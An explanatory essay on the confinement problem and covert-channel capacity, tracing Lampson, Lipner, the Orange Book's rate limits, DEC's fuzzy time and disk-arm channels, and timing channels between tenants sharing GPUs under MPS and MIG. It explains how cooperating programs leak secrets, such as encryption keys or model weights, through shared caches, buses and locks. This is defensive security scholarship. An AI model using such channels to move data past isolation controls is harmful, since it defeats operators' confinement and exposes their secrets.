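# The confinement problem and covert channel capacity on shared AI accelerators

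## Covert channels and shared GPUs: the basic ideas

A covert channel is a path that two cooperating programs use to communicate against policy, through a resource not meant for communication. Covert channels are the hard part of the confinement problem, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. The problem is how to run a program on secret data without letting it pass the data to anyone except its caller. This problem now arises on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for artificial intelligence. GPUs are expensive and often partly idle, so some operators put several tenants, which are users or workloads that don't trust each other, on one chip.

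Two tenants on one GPU can communicate even if the operator forbids it and they share no files, memory or network connection. The first tenant, which holds a secret, sends a 1 by flooding a memory unit that both tenants use and a 0 by doing nothing. The second tenant repeatedly reads its own data and times each read, interpreting a slow read as a 1 and a fast read as a 0. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, built channels of this kind on three generations of NVIDIA chips, and the fastest channel carried 44 million bits per second with an error rate below 1%. Neither program breaks an access rule, because the first reads only what it may read and the second touches only its own data.

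The first tenant is the sender and the second the receiver. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, use the older names "trojan" and "spy", and they count covert channels as a subtype of side-channel attack. Most writers distinguish the two, using "side channel" for a leak from a program that is not cooperating with the observer. Han and Talbot also demonstrated a side channel. They timed an ordinary encryption program on a GPU and worked out its full 128-bit key from variations in its running time, which took between one million and 25 million timing samples on NVIDIA's H100 chip. A cooperating sender makes data far easier to extract, because it can pick the clearest signal, keep to an agreed schedule and repeat whatever gets lost. A standard remedy for side channels is to write encryption code whose timing does not depend on the key, but this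 does not stop a sender that leaks on purpose.

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's security criteria of the 1980s (the "Orange Book"), distinguishes storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, one party changes a stored value and the other reads it. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, gives an example from Unix, which does not allow a directory to be deleted while it contains files. A program with access to secrets sends one bit by putting a file into a directory or taking it out. A program without access to the secrets then tries to delete the directory and learns the bit from whether the deletion succeeds. A timing channel carries information through how long operations take, as on the GPU above.

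Gligor keeps the distinction between storage and timing channels for consistency with the Orange Book, but sees no fundamental difference in theory. One of his timing examples closely resembles the later GPU case. Two processors share a path to memory. At agreed times, the sender either issues memory instructions or stays quiet, while the receiver times a standard set of its own memory instructions. Giving each processor a private cache does not close the channel, because both programs can fill their caches and still compete for the shared path.

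The speed of a covert channel can be given as a raw rate or as a capacity. The raw rate is the number of bits signalled per second, before error correction. Other programs on the same hardware corrupt some of those bits, so the sender has to add redundancy that lets the receiver correct them. Capacity is the highest rate at which information can be sent with arbitrarily few errors. If a channel signals 1,000 bits per second and flips one in a hundred at random, its capacity is about 919 bits per second; if it flips one in ten, about 531. Government documents use "bandwidth" to mean roughly capacity, which Gligor admits is an abuse of the term. A raw rate from an experiment is what one team's program achieved on one resource. Capacity matters more to a defender, because the next attacker may use a better code.

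### Inside a GPU

Most of the research uses NVIDIA chips and NVIDIA's vocabulary. An NVIDIA GPU consists of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), processing blocks that each hold thousands of threads at once. The V100 has 80 SMs, the A100 has 108 and the H100 has 132. A program that runs on the GPU is called a kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system kernel.

Data reaches an SM through layers of memory that become larger, slower and more widely shared with distance. Each SM has its own level-1 (L1) cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. All the SMs share an L2 cache (50 megabytes on the H100) and, beyond it, the main memory (80 gigabytes). Programs use virtual addresses, which the hardware must translate into physical locations, and translation lookaside buffers (TLBs) store recent translations. According to *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB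 Design* (2024), two neighbouring SMs share an L1 TLB, a larger cluster of SMs shares an L2 TLB, and the whole chip shares an L3 TLB. Two programs can interfere with each other at any shared level. If one program's data or translations push out the other's, the second program has to fetch them again, and it can measure the delay.

Other parts of the chip handle communication with the rest of the system. A host interface reads the commands that the central processor (CPU) has queued, and copy engines move data between GPU memory, CPU memory and other devices. The GPU usually connects to the host machine through PCIe, the standard expansion bus. NVLink, NVIDIA's own faster link, connects GPUs to one another.

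GPUs are throughput-oriented, meaning they are designed to finish as much work per second as possible, even if individual threads have to wait. When one group of threads stalls on a memory read, the SM issues instructions from another group. This keeps the hardware busy, but it also fills the queues in front of the shared units with requests from thousands of threads. A few extra cycles on one read barely slow an ordinary program, but in a covert channel those delays carry the message to the receiver.

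Elvinger, Strati and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper*, measured how much ordinary programs disturb each other this way. They ran two copying kernels on separate sets of SMs in one H100, so the kernels shared only the L2 cache and main memory. When the combined data reached 64 megabytes and no longer fitted in the cache, one kernel ran 2.15 times slower than it did alone. In another test, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, took up to 1.3 times as long to produce each token when it ran beside a copying kernel that used up memory bandwidth. These experiments did not involve an attack, but a program that can switch a slowdown on and off at will can use it to send bits, and an attacker would look for a more pronounced slowdown.

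The parallel design also multiplies the attacker's rate. Gligor noted that a sender and receiver can run many channels side by side and add their rates if the system schedules all the pairs at the same time. In 1993, only a few unusual operating systems did this. A GPU kernel normally spreads over many SMs. Han and Talbot's 44 million bits per second is the total rate from one sender and one receiver on every SM of the H100.

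### Four ways to allocate a GPU

Operators share GPUs because single tenants leave much of their capacity unused. Elvinger and colleagues cite a Microsoft measurement in which an eight-billion-parameter language model used less than 10 percent of an A100's computing power while generating text. The more of that unused capacity an operator fills with other tenants' work, the more hardware the tenants share.

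**Whole GPU per tenant.** In Kubernetes, which many data centres use to place workloads, a typical request gives exclusive access to a GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*. The tenants can still share hardware outside the chip. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) covers covert channels between GPUs connected by NVLink. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports covert communication at tens of bits per second between physically separate GPUs that shared only the host machine's memory system. The two tenants competed over page walks, the lookups a machine performs when no TLB holds the address translation it needs. Placing the tenants on separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the signal.

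**Time-slicing.** Processes take turns on the GPU, and each gets an equal share of time. Their kernels never run at the same moment, according to *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026). Taking turns can itself carry a message. Gligor describes how this works on ordinary processors, where the sender uses a longer or shorter part of its turn and the receiver measures how long it waits for its own. The GPU schedules its copy engines independently of the SMs, and different engines can work for different programs, according to NVIDIA's *Concepts*, so one tenant's copying may overlap with another's computation.

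**Multi-Process Service (MPS).** MPS lets kernels from different processes run at the same time. A server process merges the clients' command queues into one, and the GPU then treats the work almost as if it came from a single program. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* states that each client has a fully isolated address space, so one client cannot directly read another's memory. (Wang and Oswald's survey says MPS lacks this isolation, which is true only of chips before NVIDIA's Volta generation.) Clients can still affect each other's timing because they share scheduling hardware, caches and memory bandwidth. An operator can cap the portion of the GPU's threads that a client uses, but the cap doesn't reserve any threads, and kernels from two clients may run on the same SM. Han and Talbot built their channels in this mode.

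NVIDIA has been moving MPS towards stricter division. Its *Developer Tools & Techniques* describes an option to assign each client a fixed set of SMs, available on the Ampere generation (which includes the A100) and later chips. This stops collisions inside an SM, but it would not have helped with the slowdowns that Elvinger and colleagues measured, because the kernels in that study already ran on separate SMs. An earlier edition of *When to Use MPS* recommended the mode only for cooperative processes that in effect act as one application. That advice was sound for tenants who distrust each other, but it has since disappeared from the same section of the page.

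**Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)** partitions the hardware itself into at most seven instances. On an A100, the operator allocates SMs in sevenths and memory in eighths, and each portion of memory has its own cache and memory controllers. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, every instance also has a separate path through the on-chip network. MIG partitions the L2 cache and memory bandwidth, which cause most of the problems under MPS. The isolation is incomplete, although the *Introduction* concludes that one client cannot affect the work or scheduling of another, and NVIDIA's product page calls the instances "fully isolated". All instances on Ampere chips still share the L3 TLB, and *PAGE404* (2026) describes two covert channels between instances. One uses hardware counters that track accesses to memory pages. The other uses the NVIDIA driver on the host, which handles interrupts more slowly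 when several tenants need it at the same time.

A partition described as MIG can also be shared between tenants. An operator may divide one MIG instance into smaller "compute instances", which have their own SMs but share memory and copy engines, or may time-slice an instance among several tenants.

### Who the attacker is

The threat involves a sender and a receiver. The sender already runs inside the protected environment and can read the secret, but it has no network connection and shares no files or memory with outsiders. It may be a malicious library that a legitimate job loads, a job that an attacker has compromised, or a service that the data's owner uses without trusting the company behind it. The receiver is an ordinary tenant that can communicate with the outside world but isn't allowed to see the secret. It needs no special privileges, only the ability to run code on the same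 hardware and to time that code.

If the sender had a network connection, it would simply upload the secret. Gligor makes the same point about systems in which users decide who may read their files. A Trojan horse on such a system can release the data through legitimate requests, so there is little reason to worry about covert channels there. They become the main worry only after the operator has closed the ordinary routes. Gligor also leaves out administrators who abuse their privileges, because they have easier ways to leak data.

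The model is weaker in assuming that the sender and receiver run on the same hardware. Han and Talbot placed them there, and said that earlier work had assumed the same. In a real data centre, the scheduler assigns jobs to hardware. An attacker who can submit many jobs may eventually get the sender and receiver placed together, but an operator who never puts two customers on one server removes most of the opportunity.

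A defender can remove a covert channel or limit its rate. Removing it means that each tenant gets its own copy or a fixed portion of the resource instead of sharing it. Gligor lists elimination first among the methods of handling covert channels, but acknowledges that it leaves some partitions idle while other tenants could use them. GPU operators share hardware to avoid this waste. Gligor also held that wherever programs share processors, buses and memory, some covert channels will appear no matter how the trusted software is specified.

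Limiting leaves the channel in place but reduces its capacity, for instance by adding delays or noise. The capacity that remains is called the residual capacity. The Orange Book's guideline warns that techniques which slow a covert channel often slow legitimate users too. How low the capacity must be depends on the secret. At one bit per second, a terabyte of model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) would take more than 250,000 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under five minutes.

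## 1973 to 1975: Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer program passing data to a service program owned by someone else. The customer has no reason to trust the owner or the code. For example, an income tax program needs a person's income to do its job, but the person may not want the program's author to see it.

By 1973, designers knew how to stop a service from reading or changing anything the customer had not given it access to. Lampson, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, asked what harm the service could still do with the data it legitimately held. It could do its job badly, or it could leak the customer's input to its owner. He saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but the customer can use the wrong outputs as evidence in a claim for compensation. A leak normally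 produces no evidence, because the customer still gets correct results.

Lampson wanted a way to confine an arbitrary program without relying on its good behaviour, since the customer can't tell which services are honest. He accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement, and that the system might halt a program that tried to escape.

### Seven ways to leak

Lampson gave seven examples, numbered 0 to 6, of how a service can leak a customer's data to the service's owner. A service with memory can store the data and return it when the owner next calls. It can write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory. It can create a temporary file, as many honest programs must, and give access to the owner, who can read it before the service finishes and the file disappears. It can send the owner a message through the system's ordinary interprocess communication.

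The bill is harder to secure, because the owner has to get a copy of it. A service can leak information to its owner by charging $10.37 when the right price is $10.36. Lampson thought a restricted format could cut the information in a bill to a few bits or tens of bits, but cutting it to zero would take more far-reaching measures. If the owner also pays for the computing that the service uses, the service can encode data in the amount of time it consumes. Making the customer pay instead removes that channel.

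Lampson credited the last two examples to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. One uses file locks, and the other uses the load on the system. In the second, the service varies its ratio of computing to input and output, or the rate at which it fetches pages of memory from disk, and a program running at the same time detects the resulting changes in the machine's speed. Han and Talbot's sender does much the same when it floods a GPU's memory unit.

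### One bit through three file locks

Many systems prevent a file from being open for reading and writing at the same time. This rule lets a service leak data even if the service has only read access to files that its owner can write. When one program has the file open, the other program's attempt to open it fails, so the file works as a one-bit variable that both can set and test, whatever it contains.

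To set the variable to true, a program opens the file, retrying if the file is busy. To set it to false, the program closes the file. To read the variable, a program tries to open the file. The value is true if the attempt fails and false if it succeeds, in which case the program immediately closes the file again.

Fraser's scheme uses three such files, called data, send clock and receive clock. To transmit one bit:

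1. The sender sets data to the bit, then sets the send clock to true.
2. The receiver, which has been testing the send clock, sees it become true. It reads data, records the bit and sets the receive clock to true.
3. The sender sees that the receive clock is true, so it knows the bit has arrived. It sets the send clock back to false.
4. The receiver sees this and sets the receive clock back to false.
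5. The sender sees that the receive clock is false and can begin the next bit.

The two "clocks" mark whose turn it is rather than measure time. With the data file alone, the receiver could not tell two 1s in a row from one long 1. The clocks let the two programs run at any speed, and a delay on either side slows the transmission without corrupting it.

Lampson's remedy relies on the supervisor, the core of the operating system that controls files and hardware for every program. When someone tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the supervisor makes a copy. The confined program continues reading the copy and the writer proceeds normally, unable to tell that the file was open. The fix is easy once someone has spotted the leak, but Lampson thought the main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage that a supervisor provides, including things like locks that nobody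 designed to hold data.

### What Lampson meant by "covert"

Lampson sorted the leaks into three categories. Storage channels use anything the supervisor maintains that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, either soon afterwards or much later. The file locks belong in this category. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", and his only example is the service's effect on the system load.

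In 1983 Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, distinguished overt channels, which use ordinary data containers such as files and buffers, from covert channels, which use things people do not normally regard as containers, such as file locks, "device busy" flags and the passage of time. Kemmerer noted that this differed from Lampson's definition. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, described the resulting usage, in which "covert" includes both storage and timing channels, and legitimate outputs with smuggled contents are classed as "information hiding".

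| Leak | Lampson's category | Later usage |
|---|---|---|
| Files and messages | Storage | Overt channel |
| File locks | Storage | Covert storage channel |
| The bill | Legitimate | Information hiding |
| Load on the system | Covert | Covert timing channel |

So when Lampson and his early readers discuss the difficulty of closing "covert channels", they mostly mean what others now call timing channels.

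### Rules for confinement

Lampson began with the precondition that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, which prevents a service from storing data for its owner. He considered this precondition easy to enforce on most systems of the time.

Lampson's first rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. This is sufficient because a program that never transfers control to anything else cannot leak information. A call here means any transfer of control that the program causes, including transfers to the supervisor. The file lock example shows that even innocent-looking requests to the supervisor can leak information, so the rule must forbid them. The load example shows that the rule must also cover implicit transfers to the supervisor, which happen whenever a program needs a page from disk or its turn on the processor ends. A program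 that obeyed the rule could do almost nothing on a shared computer, and he called the rule "quite impractical".

Transitivity is a weaker rule. A confined program may call another program, but the system must confine that program too unless the customer trusts it. This works for libraries and helper programs but not for the supervisor, which Lampson said cannot be confined. The customer therefore has to trust the supervisor not to leak the data itself or help a confined program leak it. Both of Fraser's examples run through the supervisor, so transitivity shifts the hard part of the problem to the supervisor without solving it. The NVIDIA driver that carries a signal between tenants in *PAGE404* is in a similar position.

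Lampson argued that someone could nevertheless write a trustworthy supervisor by listing every possible channel and blocking each one. He admitted that he expected no rigorous way of finding every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he treated his own examples as a complete list for the sake of the argument. Ten years later, Kemmerer still described the methods for finding channels as mostly ad hoc. His own method was a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation. The analyst marks whether each operation reads or modifies each attribute, and an attribute that one program can modify and another can detect is a candidate channel. Kemmerer said that the table increases confidence but does not guarantee that the analyst has found every channel. Analysts of Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, found 140 variables that programs could both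 see and alter, and judged that 25 of them could serve as covert channels, according to Shmatikov's lecture slides in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*.

For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, which requires the caller to determine everything the confined program puts into them. Customers therefore set their own bills, but the service can refuse the call. Lampson compared this to the purchase orders companies already use to buy goods. The vendor publishes its prices, and the customer, or an intermediary both sides trust, computes the bill from them.

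To mask the load, the supervisor must also make the program's effect on the system match what the caller specified. It slows the program down if it does too much, and can add spurious disk traffic if it does too little. Lampson called this "conceptually straightforward" but acknowledged that the overhead might be high. If a service needs two seconds for some inputs and ten for others, the customer can hide the difference by specifying ten seconds every time, which wastes eight on the easy inputs, or by specifying less and getting no answer on the hard ones.

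### Noise, coding and a cheaper alternative

Lampson made two brief remarks that shaped later work on covert channels. One was that information theory provides codes that get a message through reliably despite the noise other programs add to the system load. Lampson noted that these codes work however small the service's effect on performance is, as long as it is not zero.

A sender can get a message through a very noisy channel by repeating it. Suppose the receiver guesses each bit correctly only 51 times in 100, and that its errors are independent. If the sender repeats each bit about 13,500 times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the vote will be right about 99 times in 100. Better codes can approach the minimum of roughly 3,500 signals per bit given by the theory of channel capacity, with errors as rare as the sender likes. Researchers later applied this theory to covert channels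 in detail. With either method the message gets through slowly, and the rate is zero only if the sender has no effect on what the receiver observes.

In *Timing Channels*, Van Vleck (1990) recalled telling Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, in about 1976 that timing channels on the Multics operating system were too slow, noisy and easily clogged to matter. A few days later, Mullen showed him two terminals. Whatever someone typed at one appeared at the other a few seconds later. The sending program either read certain pages of a public library file or left them unread. The receiving program then read the same pages and timed each read, since a page already in memory arrived faster than one on disk. Mullen ran this on a large Multics machine at MIT under average load. Even with a primitive code, the only visible errors were occasional Xs in place of letters. Van Vleck reported Mullen's view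 that noise was "irrelevant to the bandwidth", which goes too far, because noise does lower the capacity. But Mullen was right that noise wouldn't protect the system, and that a sender could use processor demand or disk caching instead of page faults.

Lampson also remarks, in a single sentence, that bounding the capacity of the covert channels is cheaper than enforcement if the customer is willing to accept some leakage. He did not say how to measure the capacity or how low it should be, and the Orange Book later tried to supply figures. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, objects that a small leak can still cause serious harm, because a capable sender can use its few bits to reveal the most damaging fact in the data.

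### Lipner's reply and virtual time

Steven Lipner answered Lampson in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, at an operating systems conference in November 1975. He connected confinement with the rules that military systems used to control access to data at several levels of classification. In the Bell-LaPadula model, the best known set of such rules, every program and file has a level. A program may not read anything above its level or, under a rule called the star property, write to anything below it. If the customer's data is secret and the service's owner has no clearance, the service cannot write to a file that the owner can read or send the owner a message. Lipner concluded that such a policy solves the problem for storage channels. According to the summary of his argument in Purdue University's lecture notes, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, identifying all the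 objects that the policy must cover is difficult but possible.

The choice of policy matters more than Lipner thought. He considered the "high water mark" rule equally good. Under that rule, a new file takes the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read. In *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, a one-page MIT memo written a few weeks before the conference, Saltzer (1975) showed that this rule opens its own channel if programs can detect that a file exists regardless of its classification. If a confined program creates fewer than 1,024 files and a program with no clearance counts them, the count can leak ten bits. The star property appears to forbid such detectable creation, and Saltzer suggested renaming it the "confinement property".

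Even the star property protects only what the policy covers. Millen recalled that he had just proved that an experimental secure kernel at the research organisation MITRE satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model when its designer explained that a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota, which the lower-level process could notice. The proof was presumably correct, but the model did not treat the quota as an object. Lampson had seen the same difficulty with storage, and a formal policy does not remove it.

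Lipner regarded time as the harder problem. Any program can estimate the time by reading a clock or counting the instructions it has executed, and can influence timing by, for instance, running a set number of instructions and then pausing. Lipner reasoned that closing timing channels would require the system to show each program a virtual time that depends only on that program's own activity. A simple version would be a clock that advances one tick for every instruction the program executes. If another program's disk traffic delayed it for a second, its clock would not advance, and it could not detect the delay.

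Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *The Confinement Problem*, give two reasons why this is hard to achieve. Programs share resources on almost every system, and each user has a sense of real time that the computer doesn't control. Someone at a terminal with a wristwatch can see that an answer came late, whatever the program's clock shows. Changing the clock also doesn't hide the order of events, which a receiver can observe without a clock. In one channel from Shmatikov's slides, the sender moves the arm of a shared disk to one side or the other, and the receiver then requests a block on each side. The disk serves the block in the arm's path first, so the order of the two replies reveals the bit.

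Lipner doubted that this was practical. He thought that closing the storage and legitimate channels would have little effect on efficiency, but that closing the covert channel would bring a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (Lipner, quoted in Hook 2009, *Confinement*). He allowed that closing it might be impossible wherever programs share physical resources. Lampson had already conceded that the penalty might be high, and the two differed mainly in how much weight they gave it.

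Van Vleck's account of Multics explains where the penalty comes from. To stop programs from signalling through their demand for the processor, the scheduler would have to reserve time slots for the more secret programs and leave the processor idle when those programs had nothing to do. Ordinary schedulers are work-conserving, meaning that they give unused time to any program with work waiting, and the receiver can measure how much time it gets. Van Vleck also disliked false clock readings, which would restrict what programs could do and add complexity. He proposed instead that no program should be able to run on secret data until someone had examined it and certified it free of Trojan horses. He expected this to be easier than the examination that a secure kernel already needs, but his proposal abandons Lampson's aim of confining an arbitrary program.

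## 1983 to today: The Orange Book's limits and their successors

Lampson's less demanding option, limiting a leak instead of closing it, requires a number. The US Defense Department supplied some in August 1983 in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which gave evaluators a scale for rating the security of computer systems. The department adopted the book as a formal standard in December 1985, with a few changes, and a directive required its use throughout the department.

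The Orange Book's scale ran from division D at the bottom through C and B to A, with numbered classes inside the divisions. Covert channel requirements began at class B2. According to Gligor's 1993 guide to these requirements, which the National Computer Security Center issued as NCSC-TG-030, a B2 developer had to search thoroughly for storage channels, measure or estimate the maximum rate of each, and make the system able to record events that might be used to exploit them. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels. Class A1 added formal methods, the mathematical analysis of a precise specification of the system.

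Lampson's customer wanted to confine one untrusted service. The Orange Book instead addressed computers that people with different clearances used at the same time, under rules like those of the Bell-LaPadula model. The threat was that a Trojan horse running at a high level would signal to a program at a low one. The hardware and software that enforced these rules made up the trusted computing base, and a covert channel passed information around it without any access check failing.

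### Three figures and where they came from

The Orange Book's numerical limits appear near its end in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a short section that gives a reason for each. The limits were advice, not requirements.

| Maximum rate | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | "High"; a secure system should not contain such channels | Many terminals of the time ran at about this speed |
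| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Such channels sit deep in a system's design and cost a lot to slow further |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit their use, wherever possible | Administrators can then detect a serious leak and deal with it |

The first reason is that the Orange Book considered it inappropriate to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device normally displayed it. The second reason is about money. Neither reason depends on what the secret is or how large it is, and Gligor conceded ten years later that no specific policy justified the values. At the acceptable rate of one bit per second, a channel carries about four megabytes in a year, or more than 600,000 words of plain text.

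### Finding the channels

A limit is useful only for channels that somebody has found. Gligor's guide covers several methods for finding them, including Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, the table of which operations read or modify which attributes. The table also has to include indirect reads. If one operation reads variable x, and another sets x according to the value of y, the first operation can reveal information about y.

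The matrix can be built from anything from an English manual to source code, but its accuracy is limited by the text the analyst starts from. Gligor compared a matrix built from the manuals of Xenix, a version of Unix, with the output of a tool that read the source code of Secure Xenix. The matrix omitted about half of the operations that could access one of three variables, and a third of those that could access another.

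Information-flow analysis starts from individual program statements. The statement "a := b" moves information from b to a. The statement "if v = k then w := b else w := c" moves information to w from v as well as from b or c, because someone who reads w may learn whether v equals k. The analyst adds a rule that information may flow from x to y only if y's security level is at least as high as x's. A tool then generates the condition that each path through the code must satisfy, and a theorem prover tries to prove it. Each condition the prover fails to prove indicates a possible covert channel.

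Flow analysis that looks only at the form of a program's statements misses no flow in the text it covers, but it raises many false alarms. An analysis of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, left 68 conditions unproved, of which 14 turned out to be covert channels. In one 20-line program, a tool reported 117 illegal flows, 116 of them false. False alarms arise because internal variables have no fixed security level. For example, a variable describing a message queue takes the level of whichever program is using the queue. Checks at run time may block every illegal use, but this kind of analysis doesn't account for them, so people had to sort the real channels from the false ones. Analysts spent two programmer-years applying a more careful method, which took the checks into account, to Secure Xenix by hand.

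Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had proposed a stricter test, called noninterference, in 1982. Program X does not interfere with program Y if Y's outputs are exactly what they would have been had X never done anything. Formally, let w be any sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from Y, let Y(w) be the output Y receives for that last input, and let w/X be w with all of X's inputs deleted. Noninterference requires that Y(w) = Y(w/X) for every w. The test raises no false alarms, but Gligor judged it impractical to apply by hand to systems of any significant size. It also suited code that keeps programs apart better than it suited a kernel full of shared variables.

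These methods worked best for storage channels. The shared resource matrix applies to timing channels in principle but gives no particular help in finding them. Gligor noted that little practical work had gone into analysing hardware. A B3 developer had to list every independent source of timing in the machine, such as the central and input/output processors, and think of ways to abuse each.

### Eliminate, limit or audit

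Once a developer had a list of channels, there were three things to do about them.

A developer can eliminate a channel by removing the feature that leaks or by partitioning the resource, and the effect on performance varies widely. Gligor thought developers could divide the names of Unix's message queues among security levels with little loss of performance, but dividing memory the same way could leave much of it idle. Developers can't partition a memory bus, so Gligor suggested dividing its use in time. The system would run programs on several processors at once only if they all had the same security level. This slows the system little when a family of related programs fills the machine, but it leaves only one processor busy when every waiting program has a different level.

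Gligor used Unix to show how noise can slow a channel. Most systems numbered new processes in order, so a receiver could create two processes and check whether their numbers were consecutive. If not, the sender had created one in between. That channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second, and assigning the numbers at random reduced the rate to almost nothing with almost no overhead.

Delay works well for channels in which the sender fills a shared table and the receiver gets an error when it asks for space. Ordinary programs rarely trigger that error, so the system can delay it with little effect on them. It works badly when the receiver reads a count that ordinary programs also read often. Designers could also run dummy programs that disturb the shared resource, which cut the capacity of typical channels by up to about 75% but also slow everyone's work.

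Auditing leaves a covert channel open and tries to deter its use. The Orange Book required only that systems be able to audit storage channels, and administrators decided whether to turn auditing on. Audit records are hard to interpret because the same system call can serve several channels as well as innocent purposes. A sender can also encrypt the data first, so an auditor may establish that something leaked without learning what. Gligor considered auditing impractical for channels through shared hardware, such as two processors competing for a bus. An operator has to remove those channels or slow them down.

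### Fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) aimed for class A1 with a security kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel was a virtual-machine monitor, software that lets several operating systems share one computer as if each had its own. DEC's engineers found that two processors competing for a shared memory bus could signal at more than 1,000 bits per second, over ten times the rate the Orange Book called high. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes how the sender spent one millisecond on each bit while the receiver counted how many of its own requests got through in that time.

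Hu, who worked at DEC, responded with a set of techniques called fuzzy time (Hu 1992, first presented in 1991). The receiver in any timing channel needs a clock to compare against, so the kernel added noise to every clock the receiver could use. It held back timer interrupts, notices that a disk or terminal operation had finished, and data arriving from devices, then delivered them together at the next tick of a random clock, whose ticks came 20 milliseconds apart on average. It also rounded the time of day to the nearest tenth of a second.

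The receiver could now take about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. A sender can try to compensate by using many levels of bus traffic instead of two, but Hu pointed out that the gain is only logarithmic. Sixteen levels carry four bits per reading, and they are much harder to tell apart when the length of each reading is random. Each processor also had its own random clock, so the sender didn't know when the receiver's readings began and ended and had to signal more slowly to communicate reliably.

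Hu reported that the bus channel fell below ten bits per second. The developers measured an overhead of 5 to 6% of processor use on benchmarks that ran several programs at once. That is very low for a software defence that slows every timing channel on the machine and runs on ordinary hardware.

The figure of below ten bits per second came from a test. Gray learned from Hu and John Wray, another DEC engineer, that the team had written a sender and a receiver and timed them. The channel's capacity is at least the rate they achieved, but a better attack could show it to be higher. Hu thought the capacity itself was too hard to calculate, and Gray tried and failed. The calculation has to find the best probability distribution over sequences of bus traffic, and even a tenth of a second of signalling allows 2^100 sequences. Trostle (1993) modelled an operating system with fuzzy time and predicted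 a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, given the VAX kernel's 20-millisecond ticks, although changes to the scheduler could close or reduce it. This may not be the channel Hu measured, but it used the same fuzzy clock. Both figures lie between the rates the Orange Book calls "acceptable" and "high".

Gray listed other drawbacks that the benchmarks didn't measure. Each disk request waits for a tick, and its reply waits for another, which should slow databases more than pure computing. Programs that control machinery in real time may need an accurate clock. The scheme also needed more than 1,400 random bits per second, and DEC used a weaker random number generator to keep up. An attacker who can predict the ticks can recover much of the original clock's precision. DEC cancelled the project before the scheme had a long trial in use.

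Gray's alternative was a bus that switches between two modes. In the shared mode, processors compete for it as usual. In the partitioned mode, each gets a fixed turn, and no other processor may use a turn that its owner leaves empty. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit decides the mode for the next interval. Assuming that the receiver can tell 100 levels of traffic apart, the channel's capacity is a little under 700 bits per second if the bus is always shared, and it falls nearly linearly to zero as the bus spends more time partitioned. Holding the channel to ten bits per second means leaving the bus in shared mode only about 1.5% of the time, so a processor with a lot to fetch gets little more than its fixed turn. Gray's design also needs special hardware and does nothing about any channel except the bus.

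Proctor and Neumann (1992) concluded in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that systems whose processors serve several security levels seem to be "inherently either impractical or unsecure". They wanted research money to go instead into disks and network units that several levels could share, connected to processors that each served only one level.

The idea of fuzzy time outlived the VAX kernel. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) applied it to cloud computing, to stop one customer's virtual machine from spying on another's through a shared cache. The x86 processors in those machines have a cycle counter that programs can read, a far finer clock than any the DEC engineers had to hide.

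### The disk-arm channel

Blurring the clocks does little against a receiver that doesn't need one, as in the disk-arm channel, where the receiver reads each bit from the order of two replies. UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* gives an example in which two virtual machines share cylinders 100 to 200 of a disk. The receiver reads cylinder 150, which leaves the arm there. To send a 1, the sender moves the arm down by reading cylinder 140. The receiver then requests cylinders 139 and 161 together, and 139 comes back first. To send a 0, the sender reads cylinder 160 instead, and 161 comes back first. Fuzzy time hides the order only if both replies arrive between the same two ticks.

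Marvin Schaefer came up with a disk-arm channel in the 1970s, and Paul Karger and Wray published an analysis of such channels in 1991. They are hard to classify because the arm's position is a stored value that one program changes and another detects, which suggests a storage channel, but the receiver detects it only through the order of events. Wray (1992) questioned the division between storage and timing channels because some channels fit neither type clearly. The classification mattered in practice because class B2 covered only storage channels, so a developer who classified the disk arm as a timing channel did not have to look for it.

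### Judging a limit without knowing the secret

Gligor's main complaint about the Orange Book's figures was that nobody can choose a limit while designing or evaluating a system, because the right limit depends on where the system is used.

In the first case, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of farmland, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" mark, leaks one image in roughly 200 seconds and 18 in an hour, which is under 0.2% of the collection. Gligor called the threat negligible because an audit would very probably catch a leak that lasted that long. This judgment is too relaxed, because the same channel would leak the whole collection in 24 days, and a sender that can choose its images may need to leak only one.

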